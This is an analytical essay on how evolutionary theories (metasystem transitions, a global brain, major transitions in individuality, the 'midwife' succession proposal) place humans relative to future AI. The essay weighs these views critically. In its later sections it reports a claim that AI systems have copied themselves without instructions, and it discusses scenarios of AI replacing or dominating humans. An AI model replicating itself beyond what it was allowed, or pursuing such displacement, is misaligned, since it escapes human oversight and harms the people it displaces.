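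Nazaretyan traces the problem back to the first stone tools. Other animals have instincts that limit killing within their species in proportion to their natural weapons, but stone tools suddenly let early humans crush one another's skulls. He thinks groups survived only if they developed new inhibitions, such as an irrational fear that the dead would take revenge. As evidence of the long-term trend, he divides violent deaths by population. Between 2000 and 2010, about 500,000 of the world's nearly seven billion people died violently each year, or roughly 7 per 100,000, which he considers a record low.

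The law is hard to test because he gives no way to measure R independently. When a society collapses, someone can always conclude that its restraints were too weak. The fall in violent deaths is better evidence, but it is an average, which is a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe that could destroy a civilisation even after centuries of growing peace.

Nazaretyan sees three possible outcomes after the singularity. Life on Earth could decline until the planet is lifeless, civilisation could stabilise for a time before collapsing, or intelligence could reach a higher level and begin to influence the cosmos. He suggests that humanity is unwittingly part of a natural selection among planetary civilisations, in which only those that can control their aggression survive.

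He is less confident than Panov that people can do it. Groups may need an enemy to hold them together, and people eventually tire of sport and games as substitutes for real conflict. He suspects that combined human–machine minds might also need an enemy. He once put civilisation's chances of surviving the century at about even, but by 2017 he thought that too optimistic. People have a much more active part in his account than in the milestone curves, because the outcome depends on whether they can find meaning in life without dividing the world into friends and enemies.

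### Cyborgs and the "human + AI" symbiosis

A strong link could also form inside individual people. Grinin and Grinin (2020), in *Cyborgization*, treat the merging of bodies with technology as part of humanity's long and growing dependence on the things it makes. In a later article, also called *Cyborgization*, they ask whether people will one day consist mainly or entirely of artificial material.

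Complete replacement of the body is hard to classify as either a strong or a weak link. A person might replace one organ at a time, and finally the brain, bit by bit. At the start, biological parts belong to a new kind of system, which is a strong link. By the end no biological parts are left, which looks like a weak link, though the person didn't leave humanity behind at any single step. Whether the person has survived depends on what makes someone the same person, and a theory of evolutionary levels can't settle that.

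People might not all be carried over on the same terms, either. Panov and colleagues summarise a forecast by Sergei Tsirel, who expects genetic modification to create new subspecies of humans. He expects serious problems by the 2070s or 2080s, perhaps as early as the 2060s, and worries about inequality and whether democracy can work among people who differ genetically.

Askar Akaev, Ilya Ilyin and Andrey Korotayev make the most confident recent forecast in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*. The Russian original, *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности*, appeared in 2025 in issue 9 of *Vestnik Rossiiskoi akademii nauk*, the journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The three put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one. They expect 15 to 20 years in which human evolution could take different paths, and think a "human +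 AI" symbiosis would put humanity on a progressive one.

They are nearly certain because the dates coincide with those of the evolutionary singularity. This is poor evidence, because the evolutionary dates come from the milestone curves, which contain no information about how to build an AI. In the lecture *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза* ("Prospects for artificial intelligence and Penrose's theorem"), Panov (2018) had already warned against confusing the two kinds of singularity and concluded that nothing pointed to strong AI in any foreseeable future.

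Some of Panov's evidence was weak even then. He said that machine translation had barely improved since the early 1990s, although neural networks had recently made it much better. His stronger evidence was that researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still could not simulate its full behaviour, but AI has since advanced a long way without copying a brain. If he had been right, the scheme would have implied a strong link, because AI would have continued to depend on people. Akaev and colleagues also expect a symbiosis, but for nearly the opposite reason, because they think human-level AI is imminent. If AI then passes the human level, the symbiosis will last only if people can enforce it or AI prefers it.

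Akaev recognises this danger. According to Farabi University's *The symbiosis of humans and AI opens up new horizons of knowledge*, he says that AI could become a benevolent assistant or a competitor that displaces people from their intellectual and social roles, and that it is critical to control it now. Human-AI symbiosis is therefore better understood as a goal than as a prediction.

### Telling which link is forming

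Today's cooperation between people and AI can't settle the question. Heavy elements spend a long time inside the star that made them before an explosion releases them, so an observer who looked too early might think they were a permanent part of it. A weak link between humans and AI could also start with years of close cooperation. The "super-system" that Panov and colleagues see forming is therefore compatible with either future.

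Faster self-improvement by AI doesn't settle what is carried over. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading AI developers believe machines are beginning to accelerate their own evolution. If the developers are right, AI is becoming less dependent on people for research, but it may still depend on them for everything else.

Better evidence would come from estimating how long AI systems would keep working and improving without human help. At present that is probably not long, because people run the power stations, mines and chip factories. A weak link would become more likely if robots took over those jobs, including making more robots, and if teams of people and AI lost their advantage over AI alone, and a strong link would become more likely if some human contribution stayed necessary while AI improved at everything around it.

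None of these tests covers the case in which AI could leave but chooses to stay. Testing that case would require evidence about what AI systems want, and whether they would still want it once they no longer needed anyone's help.

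## Humans as parts of a global brain: the theory of metasystem transitions

Panov and colleagues leave open whether the next evolutionary level will include humans. The theory of metasystem transitions suggests that it will, because older systems keep working under the new level that controls them. A metasystem transition is the emergence of a new level of control over previously independent systems. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist, used the idea in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) to trace evolution from the first moving animals to modern science.

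### Control of control

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, a page by Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, defines the term. Take a system S and make copies of it, perhaps with variations. Join the copies into a larger system S′, and add a mechanism that controls what they do and how they multiply. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. If A is the highest activity in the old system, the transition creates a new activity A′:

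control of A = A′

Cells became animals through metasystem transitions, and conscripts become an army in the same way. Turchin found six such transitions between the first organs of motion and human society.

| Existing activity | Control of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | A simple animal moves through water to reach fresh food |
| Movement | Irritability (simple reflex) | A hydra squeezes itself into a ball when a needle pricks it |
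| Irritability | Complex reflex | An ant follows elaborate programmes that are fixed at birth |
| Reflex | Association | A dog learns that it can jump a fence from a bench |
| Association | Thinking | Someone without a hammer drives in a nail with a bust of Napoleon |
| Thinking | Culture | People share a language and a way of counting |

In a hydra, a small freshwater animal, sensory cells connect directly to the cells that drive the muscles. *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, the book's first chapter, calculates what an animal gains from having other nerve cells between them. If three sensory cells each connect to one of three output cells, and each connection can either start an action or stop it, there are 2³, or 8, possible patterns of behaviour. If each output can instead depend on all three sensory cells, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million. With a hundred of each, there are far too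 many patterns to search by trial and error. Turchin's solution is a hierarchy in which higher centres control lower ones.

The step to thinking depends on imagination. According to Turchin, an animal connects two things only if it has met them together. A dog knows that benches can be moved and that it can jump a fence from a bench, but it won't drag the bench to the fence unless someone teaches it to. A person can combine the two facts in imagination before acting. Language then lets people build models outside their heads. A scout who bends a finger for every enemy who enters a cave, and straightens one for every enemy who leaves, can keep a count that he couldn't hold in his mind. Others can learn the method and improve it, so Turchin regards language as a shared extension of everyone's brain.

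Each step leaves the earlier activities in place, so a mathematician still pulls her hand away from a hot stove. The lower systems also multiply, because a control that can coordinate many copies makes more of them worthwhile. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of cells, whose numbers in a single organism grew enormously once they could cooperate. Turchin explains the large human cortex the same way, as extra storage for associations that thinking could use.

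However, the old systems lose their authority. Turchin writes that thinking "demotes" the instincts, so that a hungry person can refuse food for the sake of a cause. If a new level of control forms above human thinking, the same pattern implies that people will survive inside it, but that it will be able to override their wishes.

### A brain made of traces

Turchin described society as a single "super-being". Its body is all people and the things they make, and its nervous system is language. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Francis Heylighen explains how this being could acquire a brain without anyone designing it.

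Heylighen starts with ephemeralization, Buckminster Fuller's word for doing more with less. Competition favours whoever gets more out of the same time, energy or material. By Heylighen's estimate, a letter that took a month to deliver on horseback carried information at 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second, the first computer links 300, and fibre-optic cables billions. As distance matters less, each person's actions affect more strangers, and people get in one another's way more often. Heylighen calls this social friction, and he expects evolution to favour arrangements that reduce it.

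Some of these arrangements need no agreement. An animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, the next animal takes the easier route and flattens the grass further, and eventually there is a path. This is stigmergy, in which one agent leaves a trace in a shared environment and the trace prompts another agent to act. Once the path exists, it guides the animals far more than any one of them alters it, and in Heylighen's terms the passive medium has become a mediator.

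Heylighen thinks the same thing is happening to the Internet. People link to web pages they like, and Google's ranking uses those links to guide others there, much as a brain strengthens the connections it uses successfully. Google only ranks what already exists, but people on Wikipedia create something new by editing text that strangers have left. Heylighen compares this to taking notes while thinking, which lets parts of the brain with few direct connections use one another's results. He expects the web to learn from its users until it directs their interactions and eventually controls them, at which point it would be a global brain.

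Wikipedia is a weaker example than he suggests. He says it works without hierarchical control and without contributors needing to talk to each other, but it has discussion pages, written policies and administrators who can block people. Contributors coordinate much of their work through traces left in a shared medium, and the rest through ordinary institutions.

Heylighen's comparisons between people and the brain vary, although the usual summary is that humans are to the global brain roughly what neurons are to a human brain. When he discusses links, he compares web pages to neurons and the people browsing them to bursts of activity that pass from one neuron to the next. When he discusses Wikipedia, he compares each person to a whole module of the brain. The choice of comparison affects how permanent people seem, because a neuron is a lasting part of the brain and a burst of activity is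 over in an instant.

### Growth without more people

Heylighen connects this account to the population hyperbola through a model by Korotayev and two colleagues. It relies on the same feedback between people and inventions as Kremer's. If N is population, T is the productivity of technology and c is a constant, then

dT/dt = cNT

The model accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, when the demographic transition ended the pattern.

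Heylighen argues that the feedback may have continued, with hyperbolic growth shifting from the number of people to "human potential". When life becomes safer, parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Healthier and better-educated people are more likely to innovate, and their innovations improve health and education further.

To see what this requires, hold the population constant and let h stand for the potential of each person:

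dT/dt = cNhT

Technology grows only exponentially if h is constant, but growth is hyperbolic again if h rises in proportion to T, because the right-hand side then contains T². The argument therefore depends on human potential continuing to rise with technology. Health and schooling can't raise it forever, since people have limited time to study. Machines that help people think could raise h much further, but then more and more of the "human" potential would be in the machines.

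Heylighen admits that human potential is hard to measure and suggests tracking productivity instead. He puts the singularity at around 2040, give or take a decade or two, based on other people's estimates. One of these is the 1960 population forecast for 2026, which should carry no weight if population stopped following a hyperbola in 1962. He puts little emphasis on the date and interprets the singularity as the metasystem transition to a global brain. That interpretation comes from his theory of evolution, since the same growth could occur without a new level of control.

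### One mind or many

*Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, by Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin on the Principia Cybernetica Web, describes a possible future in which people connect their nervous systems directly to machines and to each other. It leaves open whether to regard the result as one being or as a society.

In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn expect only a small part of humanity to integrate, because integration must be voluntary and people differ in how much they want immortality. They point out that simple organisms still make up most of the Earth's living matter. The rest of humanity would live on as "human plankton", while the integrated part would ultimately control the universe. The theory therefore preserves the old level, but most people might survive outside the new one and have no power over it.

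Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, offer an alternative in which many kinds of intelligence interact without having to merge. The participants could be humans, cyborgs, robots, organisations or even augmented dolphins. Each has its own worldview, made of parts that it can replace or exchange with others. Participants choose whether to cooperate, and they form temporary coalitions around shared interests, as people do in open-source software projects, instead of living under fixed governments.

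Veitas and Weinbaum think diversity would help society cope with change that is too fast for anyone to understand. They also expect technology to create such abundance that survival is taken for granted. This expectation is doubtful, because enough energy to keep every human comfortable might be far too little for a mind that can always use more computing power. Cooperation would then do little to protect humans, since it would be optional.

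Cadell Last's version gives people more responsibility for the outcome. In *Big Historical Foundations for Deep Future Speculations*, Last (2015) divides cosmic evolution into physical, biological and cultural eras, and describes humans as the passage from biological evolution to cultural and technological evolution, which may give rise to technological life. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Last identifies three metasystem transitions in human history and looks for patterns that might apply to the next.

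In *Symbolic Orders and the Structure of Universal Internalization*, Last also objects that the usual viewpoint of Big History leaves observers outside the system they describe, which limits what it can explain about human symbols and identities. Last's *Cosmic Evolutionary Philosophy and a Dialectical Approach to Technological Singularity* (2018) argues that whether reality reaches a higher unity depends on the collective action of many human observers. This is a useful corrective to Chaisson's view that people could not halt the growth of machines. But billions of observers who want different things may not act collectively, and Last's claim gives no reason to expect that they will.

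### A function that needs freedom

The population equation counts people but gives them no particular job, and Restrepo's model gives them jobs that compute can take over. In Turchin's theory, the larger system depends on a function that people perform, which gives them a reason to persist that the equations lack. When cells joined to form animals, they kept consuming food and dividing, which kept the animal alive. Turchin says the equivalent function for a human being is "the creative act of free will". A society that suppressed it would lose its source of new ideas and stop evolving.

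*The Cybernetic Manifesto* extends this to individuals. Natural selection tests new genes in new bodies, so old bodies have to die. Culture tests ideas, and ideas come from brains, so Turchin and Joslyn call losing a brain an "evolutionary absurdity". Their argument overlooks a possible benefit of turnover, since new ideas sometimes spread only when the people who resist them retire.

Comparing people with cells or neurons leaves out people's interests. Neurons have no interests, so fairness to them isn't an issue. Turchin saw that a crude version of his theory could support a totalitarian state, and he had personal reasons to take that danger seriously. He argued that totalitarianism destroys the creativity that integration depends on, and is therefore "doomed to rot and decay".

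That reply protects people only as far as their creativity requires. A society could give its inventors great freedom and treat everyone else badly. Turchin had little sympathy for people without higher ambitions and said they would leave no trace. The biological precedent is also less reassuring than he suggests. Cells in a body keep their functions but lose their freedom. The body's signals control when they divide and cause many of them to die, and cells that multiply without that control are cancerous.

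### Recognising the new level

Turchin and Joslyn think the formula "control of A = A′" can identify a metasystem transition even when nobody knows how the system is built, but it is hard to decide what counts as control. In his foreword to Turchin's book, the historian Loren Graham wondered whether readers could get a clear understanding of the term from the book. Turchin and Joslyn apply it to both the origin of human society and Fortran, an early programming language. If the standard is that loose, a search engine that influences what billions of people read might already qualify as a global brain.

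Turchin has a stricter standard for a new stage of evolution. An anthill is a metasystem, but he calls it a blind alley because joining ants together produces no new models of the world. Human society meets this standard because people create models together that none of them could create alone. But society has met it for thousands of years, so the standard can't be used to tell when a further level has formed above society.

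Heylighen's definition of an agent suggests a better test. An agent pursues a goal and counteracts whatever pushes it off course, as a body does when it keeps its temperature steady. A global brain should therefore hold humanity to some goal even when powerful members resist. Existing evidence suggests that nothing does this yet. *Information-energy metasystem model* describes humanity as developing into a superorganism, but finds its present control systems inadequate for aligning humanity around a stable global goal. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), by Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell, argues that human society remains weakly integrated because people who cooperate also keep competing with each other, and that the path to global integration looks long and difficult. Biologists have other criteria for a new level of organization, based on selection and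 reproduction.

### Replacing the parts

A system can keep a level of organisation while replacing everything in it. *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* presents this as good news, because the whole would survive the death of any biological part. It also means the whole could do without any particular person, and perhaps eventually without people. Heylighen says either people or software agents can do the searching in his global brain. Veitas and Weinbaum think interactions between agents shape society much more than the agents' own characteristics do, which leaves little reason to prefer human agents.

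Turchin's defence is that people do the creative work. In *From Step to Step*, another chapter of his book, he calls the human being the "permanent moving force" of production. People made tools, then tools for making tools, then engines and machines to control the engines. Turchin expected machines to take over each activity once someone had reduced it to rules, freeing people to work at the next level up. He described the boundary between creative and uncreative work as "steadily crawling upward".

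Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, describe a case where a person was still needed above that boundary. An automated program discarded one detector's record of a gravitational wave because a glitch had spoiled part of the signal. A scientist, Reed Essick, checked the data by hand and recovered the first observation of two neutron stars merging. Logan and Braga conclude that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence, but the program's mistake doesn't support so strong a claim, because better software could have made the same check. Epoch AI's tests are better evidence that, in late 2026, people still supplied judgement that AI lacked.

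In Turchin's theory, evolution can continue only if creativity persists, but humans need not always be its source. If AI could set its own goals and create new levels of control, it could perform the function he assigned to people. He acknowledged a similar possibility when he wondered whether humans might be "unsuitable material" for further integration and other forms of life might take evolution further.

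Turchin also gave a reason for keeping people that doesn't depend on their being useful. Evolution may be heading for a dead end, so it is safer to preserve as many variations as possible. On this view, even a successful machine civilisation should keep humans as a way back. But he added that the variations could survive in "miniature, compressed form", so a small reserve of humans, or even a store of human DNA and books, might be enough.

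## Humans and AI as one evolving individual: tests from biology

Turchin's sign of a new level of organisation was a new kind of control. Evolutionary biologists usually ask instead whether things that once reproduced separately now reproduce only as parts of something larger. In 2023 the biologist Paul Rainey argued that people and AI could undergo this change together, and that a rule about what parents pass on to their children might be enough to start it.

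### The major transitions

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) set out the theory behind this argument in *The major evolutionary transitions*. They saw no theoretical reason for living things to become more complex over time, but suggested that some lineages had done so through a few large changes in how life stores and transmits information. Several of these changes also produced a new kind of individual. Separate genes joined into genomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

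*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives two conditions for a group to become a new kind of individual. Parts that could once reproduce alone must now reproduce only within the whole, and they must have so little conflict that the whole acts like a single organism. Many close-knit groups meet only one condition or neither.

| Group | Do the parts need the group to reproduce? | Is conflict negligible? |
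|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | Yes | No, 5 to 14 per cent compete to become queens |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Human society | No | No |

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, still lists human societies with language as a major transition, partly because language is a new way to pass on information. By that standard, AI might already qualify. *Cognition spaces* (2026) notes that for most of history, memes (ideas, words and habits that spread by copying) could exist only in human minds and institutions, whereas language models now copy and recombine them quickly and cheaply. But a new way to pass on information need not create a new individual, since printing changed how ideas spread without making readers and books reproduce together.

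### How a bacterium became a mitochondrion

Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which release energy from food in nearly all complex cells. Biologists call this merger an egalitarian transition because the partners were unrelated. In a fraternal transition, such as the origin of animals, the partners are related.

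The bacterium gained shelter, a steady supply of food and a place in every descendant of its host. Its own descendants are mitochondria, and a single human liver cell can contain more than a thousand of them. In exchange, the bacterium lost its independence. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has 37. Genes in the cell's nucleus encode more than a thousand other proteins that mitochondria use, so a mitochondrion can't reproduce outside the cell.

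Inheritance keeps the partners' interests aligned. Mitochondria normally pass from mother to child, so they can spread only if their host has offspring. Some conflict remains. In many plants, mitochondria pass through seeds but not pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant then makes more seeds. West and colleagues mention this male sterility as a case where one part of an organism benefits at the expense of the rest.

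Becoming an organelle, a working part of a cell, doesn't guarantee a permanent place either. West and colleagues note that some parasites of humans have lost their mitochondria, although biologists have since found shrunken remnants in several.

### Rainey's missing condition

Natural selection requires individuals that differ, differences that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring that resemble their parents. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that outside circumstances can give a pair or group these properties before it has evolved a way to reproduce as a unit. He calls this ecological scaffolding.

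He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. The experimenters put a mixture of the two into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used two samples from each survivor to start new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow, both strains survived. The bacteria could not reproduce as a pair, so the experimenters did it for them, and selection between pairs overcame the green cells' advantage.

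Rainey thinks a law or custom could do the same for people and AI. An AI that learns from its user becomes different from other people's, so human–AI pairs vary. Phones already influence people's health, travel and choice of partner, so these differences could affect how many children people have. The pairs lack joint inheritance, because children inherit genes but AI devices don't have offspring. If the law required everyone to carry an AI device, and required parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child, each pair would have descendants that resembled it in both parts.

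Rainey points out that families already do some of this when they hand down phones with apps and subscriptions on them. He expects that selection under such a law would favour pairs that work well together, and that people would become more dependent on their devices, until the partnership continued without the law.

A standard equation from animal breeding shows why copying matters:

change in the next generation = r × S

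S is how far the parents' average on some trait exceeds the population's, counting each parent once per child, and r measures how closely children resemble their parents. Suppose S is 10 points for a trait of the AI, such as how cautious its advice is. If children receive exact copies of their parents' AI, r is 1 and the average rises by 10 points. If half of the difference carries over, r is 0.5 and the average rises by 5. If every child gets whatever model is on sale, r is 0, and selection on the human-AI pairs has no effect on the AI, however much its advice affects family size.

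Like an AI device, a hammer can pass from parent to child and help its owner survive. Rainey accepts the similarity but thinks AI is different because it learns and responds to its user, which could make user and AI dependent on each other much faster. But a device that adapts quickly to the child may soon lose what it learned from the parent, which weakens inheritance and lowers r. To evolve as Rainey describes, the AI would need to keep some inherited traits for decades while adapting in other ways.

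Another difficulty is that humans evolve slowly. *Pan-Evo* (2024) considers whether people might lose mental abilities that AI makes unnecessary, since large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. It estimates that selection could take thousands of generations to change the frequency of the relevant genes substantially. At 25 years per generation, even a thousand generations would take 25,000 years. People could become dependent on AI through habit in a few years, but habits are easier to reverse than the loss of a gene.

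### Who controls whose reproduction

Rainey's devices at first depend entirely on people, who decide whether to have children and copy the files. That control could weaken. An AI that influences whom people marry already affects their reproduction, and Rainey suggests that future devices might largely determine how their own information is passed on. He also worries that states or religious groups could tamper with the devices' contents to steer behaviour across generations.

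By analogy with mitochondria, he thinks it would work best for a child to inherit an AI from only one parent, because two inherited AIs might conflict. Even if this rule would make the human and AI evolve as a unit, that gives parents no reason to want it, and a child might prefer to choose her own AI.

Rainey considers a worse outcome in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026). "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from humans, instead of from an unrelated partner. Making the component does not protect the lineage from becoming subordinate to it. In the complex cell, the archaeon's descendants became the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondria, a subordinate source of energy. Rainey writes that if selection acted on human–AI composites, humans could end up like the mitochondria, necessary but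 not in charge.

The biologist Michael Hochberg, who wrote a 2025 paper on the idea with Rainey, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says such a change is not "necessarily threatening", because many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the resulting organisms, but their stability does little for the parts that lost their autonomy. Rainey says that a society in which only one lineage bred, as in a beehive, would seem horrific to people alive today.

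It is also unclear how capable the human parts would remain. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that intelligent parts can be more useful to a larger unit, but simpler ones are easier to control. Selection could therefore favour either creative people or obedient ones.

Rainey's 2026 paper adds a route through businesses, which compete but don't normally have offspring. If a firm stored its routines, training and decision-making in an AI, someone could copy the AI to a new site, where it would recruit staff and run a similar firm. Firms that left more copies would become more common, and they would keep people who complied with the AI's routines. This could happen much faster than human generations allow, but each new firm would inherit only the AI and hire its people from outside. Humans would then be more like the gut bacteria that an animal picks up from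 its surroundings than like mitochondria.

In a follow-up, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt also considers organisations, but says it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI could become subject to this kind of evolution.

### Closure instead of reproduction

The Dutch ecologist Gerard Jagers op Akkerhuis defines levels without requiring reproduction. His operator hierarchy ranks physical systems from elementary particles through atoms, molecules and cells to animals with brains. Each new level requires a new "dual closure", which combines a process that loops back on itself with a structure that bounds it. In a bacterium, the loop is a set of molecules that help produce one another, and the boundary is the cell membrane. In an animal with a brain, which he calls a memon, the loop is a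 network of neurons, and the senses and muscles form its interface with the world.

West and colleagues' reproduction test classes a honeybee colony as an individual, but under Jagers op Akkerhuis's closure test it is a group of interacting animals. A person and an AI device also fail the closure test, however much they depend on each other. They could pass Rainey's test by leaving descendants together and still not form a new level of organization under the closure test.

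In a 2001 paper, "Extrapolating a hierarchy of building block systems towards future neural network organisms", Jagers op Akkerhuis extended the hierarchy into the future. He expected the next memon to be able to copy its knowledge by copying the structure of its network. Brains can't do this, so his forecast suggests a technical successor.

Part of Jagers op Akkerhuis's forecast has come true, since engineers can copy a trained neural network exactly. But a file of network settings has no closed loop until a computer runs it, and a model that runs on thousands of chips for millions of users has no obvious boundary. A robot that carried its own network and senses would be a better candidate for the next rung. Humans would have built it without becoming part of it, so their connection to it would be a weak link in Panov's terms. The forecast also depends on the pattern of earlier rungs continuing,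 and Jagers op Akkerhuis inferred that pattern from only a few rungs.

### Genes, memes and Turenes

In *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman (2024) starts from information instead of organisms. He uses "prene" for any basic unit of information that physical things can store. A prene is a gene if at least one molecule of DNA or RNA stores it, a meme if a brain does, and a "Turene", after Alan Turing, if a computer does. Hamlet's soliloquy is both a meme and a Turene. A prene becomes extinct when no copies are left, and Adleman's first proposition is that all prenes struggle to avoid extinction.

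On this view, prenes can outlive the kind of body that first carried them, and Adleman describes people as "merely evanescent creatures swirling in their wake". The smallpox genome has been in computer files since the early 1990s, so destroying the last virus would not make smallpox extinct. By the same reasoning, genes may have served their purpose once they produced brains that could build computers. Information could then continue to evolve in machines, and living things would no longer be necessary.

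But the words "purpose" and "struggle" go beyond what the theory supports. Selection explains why copied information becomes common. It doesn't give a gene any interest in the computers its carriers build. Copy number is also a poor measure of human survival. Databases contain human genomes, so if everyone died and one database remained, the genes in it would not be extinct by Adleman's definition. Nor are the three kinds of prene evolutionary levels, since Turenes don't consist of genes. The three kinds differ only in where they are stored.

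Adleman's account of soldiers helps test Rainey's idea. A soldier who dies in a civil war may not help his genes spread, because the people he protects are often no more closely related to him than the enemy. Adleman attributes the sacrifice to beliefs, which can spread to new brains without the soldier having children. Such information can keep spreading even if it harms its carrier's chances of reproducing, the kind of conflict that inheritance through mothers largely prevents in mitochondria.

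### Testing the AI of 2026

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human–AI pairs differ | Partly: assistants can keep personal records, but many people use the same few models |
| The differences affect how many children people have | Plausible but unproven |
| Children inherit their parents' AI | Rarely, beyond shared accounts and devices |
| Neither part can reproduce without the other | No: people can have children without AI, but AI needs people to build and power its computers |
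| Conflict is negligible | No: models spread mainly through their makers' choices and sales |

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A company earns the same subscription from a user with no children as from one with five, so an assistant that took up so much of people's time that they never met a partner could still spread to millions of new users. Rainey's law would favor devices that help their owners' families only if the AI could not also spread by other routes, and software is very easy to copy.

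In his 2026 paper, Rainey argues that current language models don't meet the definition of a new individual. They persist and accumulate improvements as developers retrain them, but they don't have descendants of their own in the Darwinian sense. They could still affect human evolution by changing which people have more children, as farming and cities have done.

Frequent use of AI is weak evidence for an evolutionary transition. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separates whether a human and an AI reproduce as a unit from whether they think as one, and describes five degrees of integration, from using a tool to sharing a single system of memory and judgement. People commonly use AI for tasks such as finding and organising information, but nobody has shown that the closest degree exists. Evidence for it would include an AI's record of an event changing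 how a person later remembers it, while the person's recollection also changes the record. A couple who never had children could meet that test with their AI, so it can't replace the test of reproduction.

Following families would provide better evidence for Rainey's transition. Researchers would need to find that children's AIs still resembled their parents' AIs after years of use, and that some kinds of human-AI pair consistently left more descendants. They could also swap AIs between families, much as biologists swap microbes between hosts. If people did as well with a stranger's AI as with an inherited one, the human and AI lineages would not have adapted to each other.

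### Partner, organelle or discarded ancestor

Partners cooperate, but each can reproduce alone. Peas and beans, for example, house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. The plants can grow without these bacteria, and they give more resources to the ones that help more. People have similar leverage over AI as long as they can switch to another model or do without one. An organelle can no longer reproduce alone, and the rest of the cell controls its reproduction. A discarded ancestor helped to produce a new lineage that no longer needs it.

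AI currently depends on people to reproduce, because people decide which models to train, copy and retire. AI is therefore more like a domesticated crop than people are like mitochondria. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the comparison to domestication in the title of a 2026 commentary, "Domesticated, not feral".

Boudry was responding to a warning from Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who helped found the theory of major transitions. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises their distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which AI systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment selects them. Szathmáry told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that, without action, evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans".

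Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks Müller and his co-authors overstate how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. They concede that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system can evolve.

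*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) sets a stricter condition, arguing that computers can't replace humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Copying software falls well short of this, because people still build and power the machines it runs on. The condition is right as a test of whether computers could replace humans permanently, but it is too strict as a test of danger, since a virus can kill its host even though it needs the host's cells to reproduce.

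People could also become dependent on AI while AI became independent of people. Humans' inability to leave the system would not then guarantee them a place in it. The ancestors of the parasites that lost their mitochondria depended on mitochondria for energy before evolving to live without them.

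## Humans as makers of their successors: claims of purpose and their critics

Rainey sees a danger that people will end up subordinate to AI. Some other writers welcome that prospect because they think the purpose of humans is to make artificial minds. They expect succession, the replacement of humans by artificial beings as the leading form of intelligence. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, calls this the "midwife proposal" because humans help a higher form of life into the world and then have no further role.

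People have a clearer role in this proposal than in most of the equations. But its supporters usually claim both that succession is coming and that it would be good, and these two claims need separate evidence.

### Mind children, cyborgs and a thinking universe

Hans Moravec set out an early version of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes his description of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec expected these children of human culture to spread outwards from the Sun, "converting nonlife into mind", and perhaps to merge with similar civilisations until the whole universe could think.

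This forecast is attractive because of a claim about identity. Moravec held that a person is a pattern, not the body that carries it: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." If he was right, people could move into machines and lose nothing important. The New Atlantis objects that a mind with new senses, perfect memory and far greater speed would have so little in common with the original that the move might be "the death of the self". A simpler objection is that a machine could copy the pattern while the original person was still alive, and few people in that position would agree that they could now die without loss.

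The scientist James Lovelock was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that the Earth regulates itself much as an organism does. In *Novacene* (2019), he divided the planet's history by how sunlight was used. Photosynthesis let living things capture and store it, and steam engines later let humans turn the stored energy into work. In the coming age, the Novacene, he predicted that machines that redesign themselves would turn sunlight into information. He expected these "cyborgs" to think about 10,000 times as fast as people.

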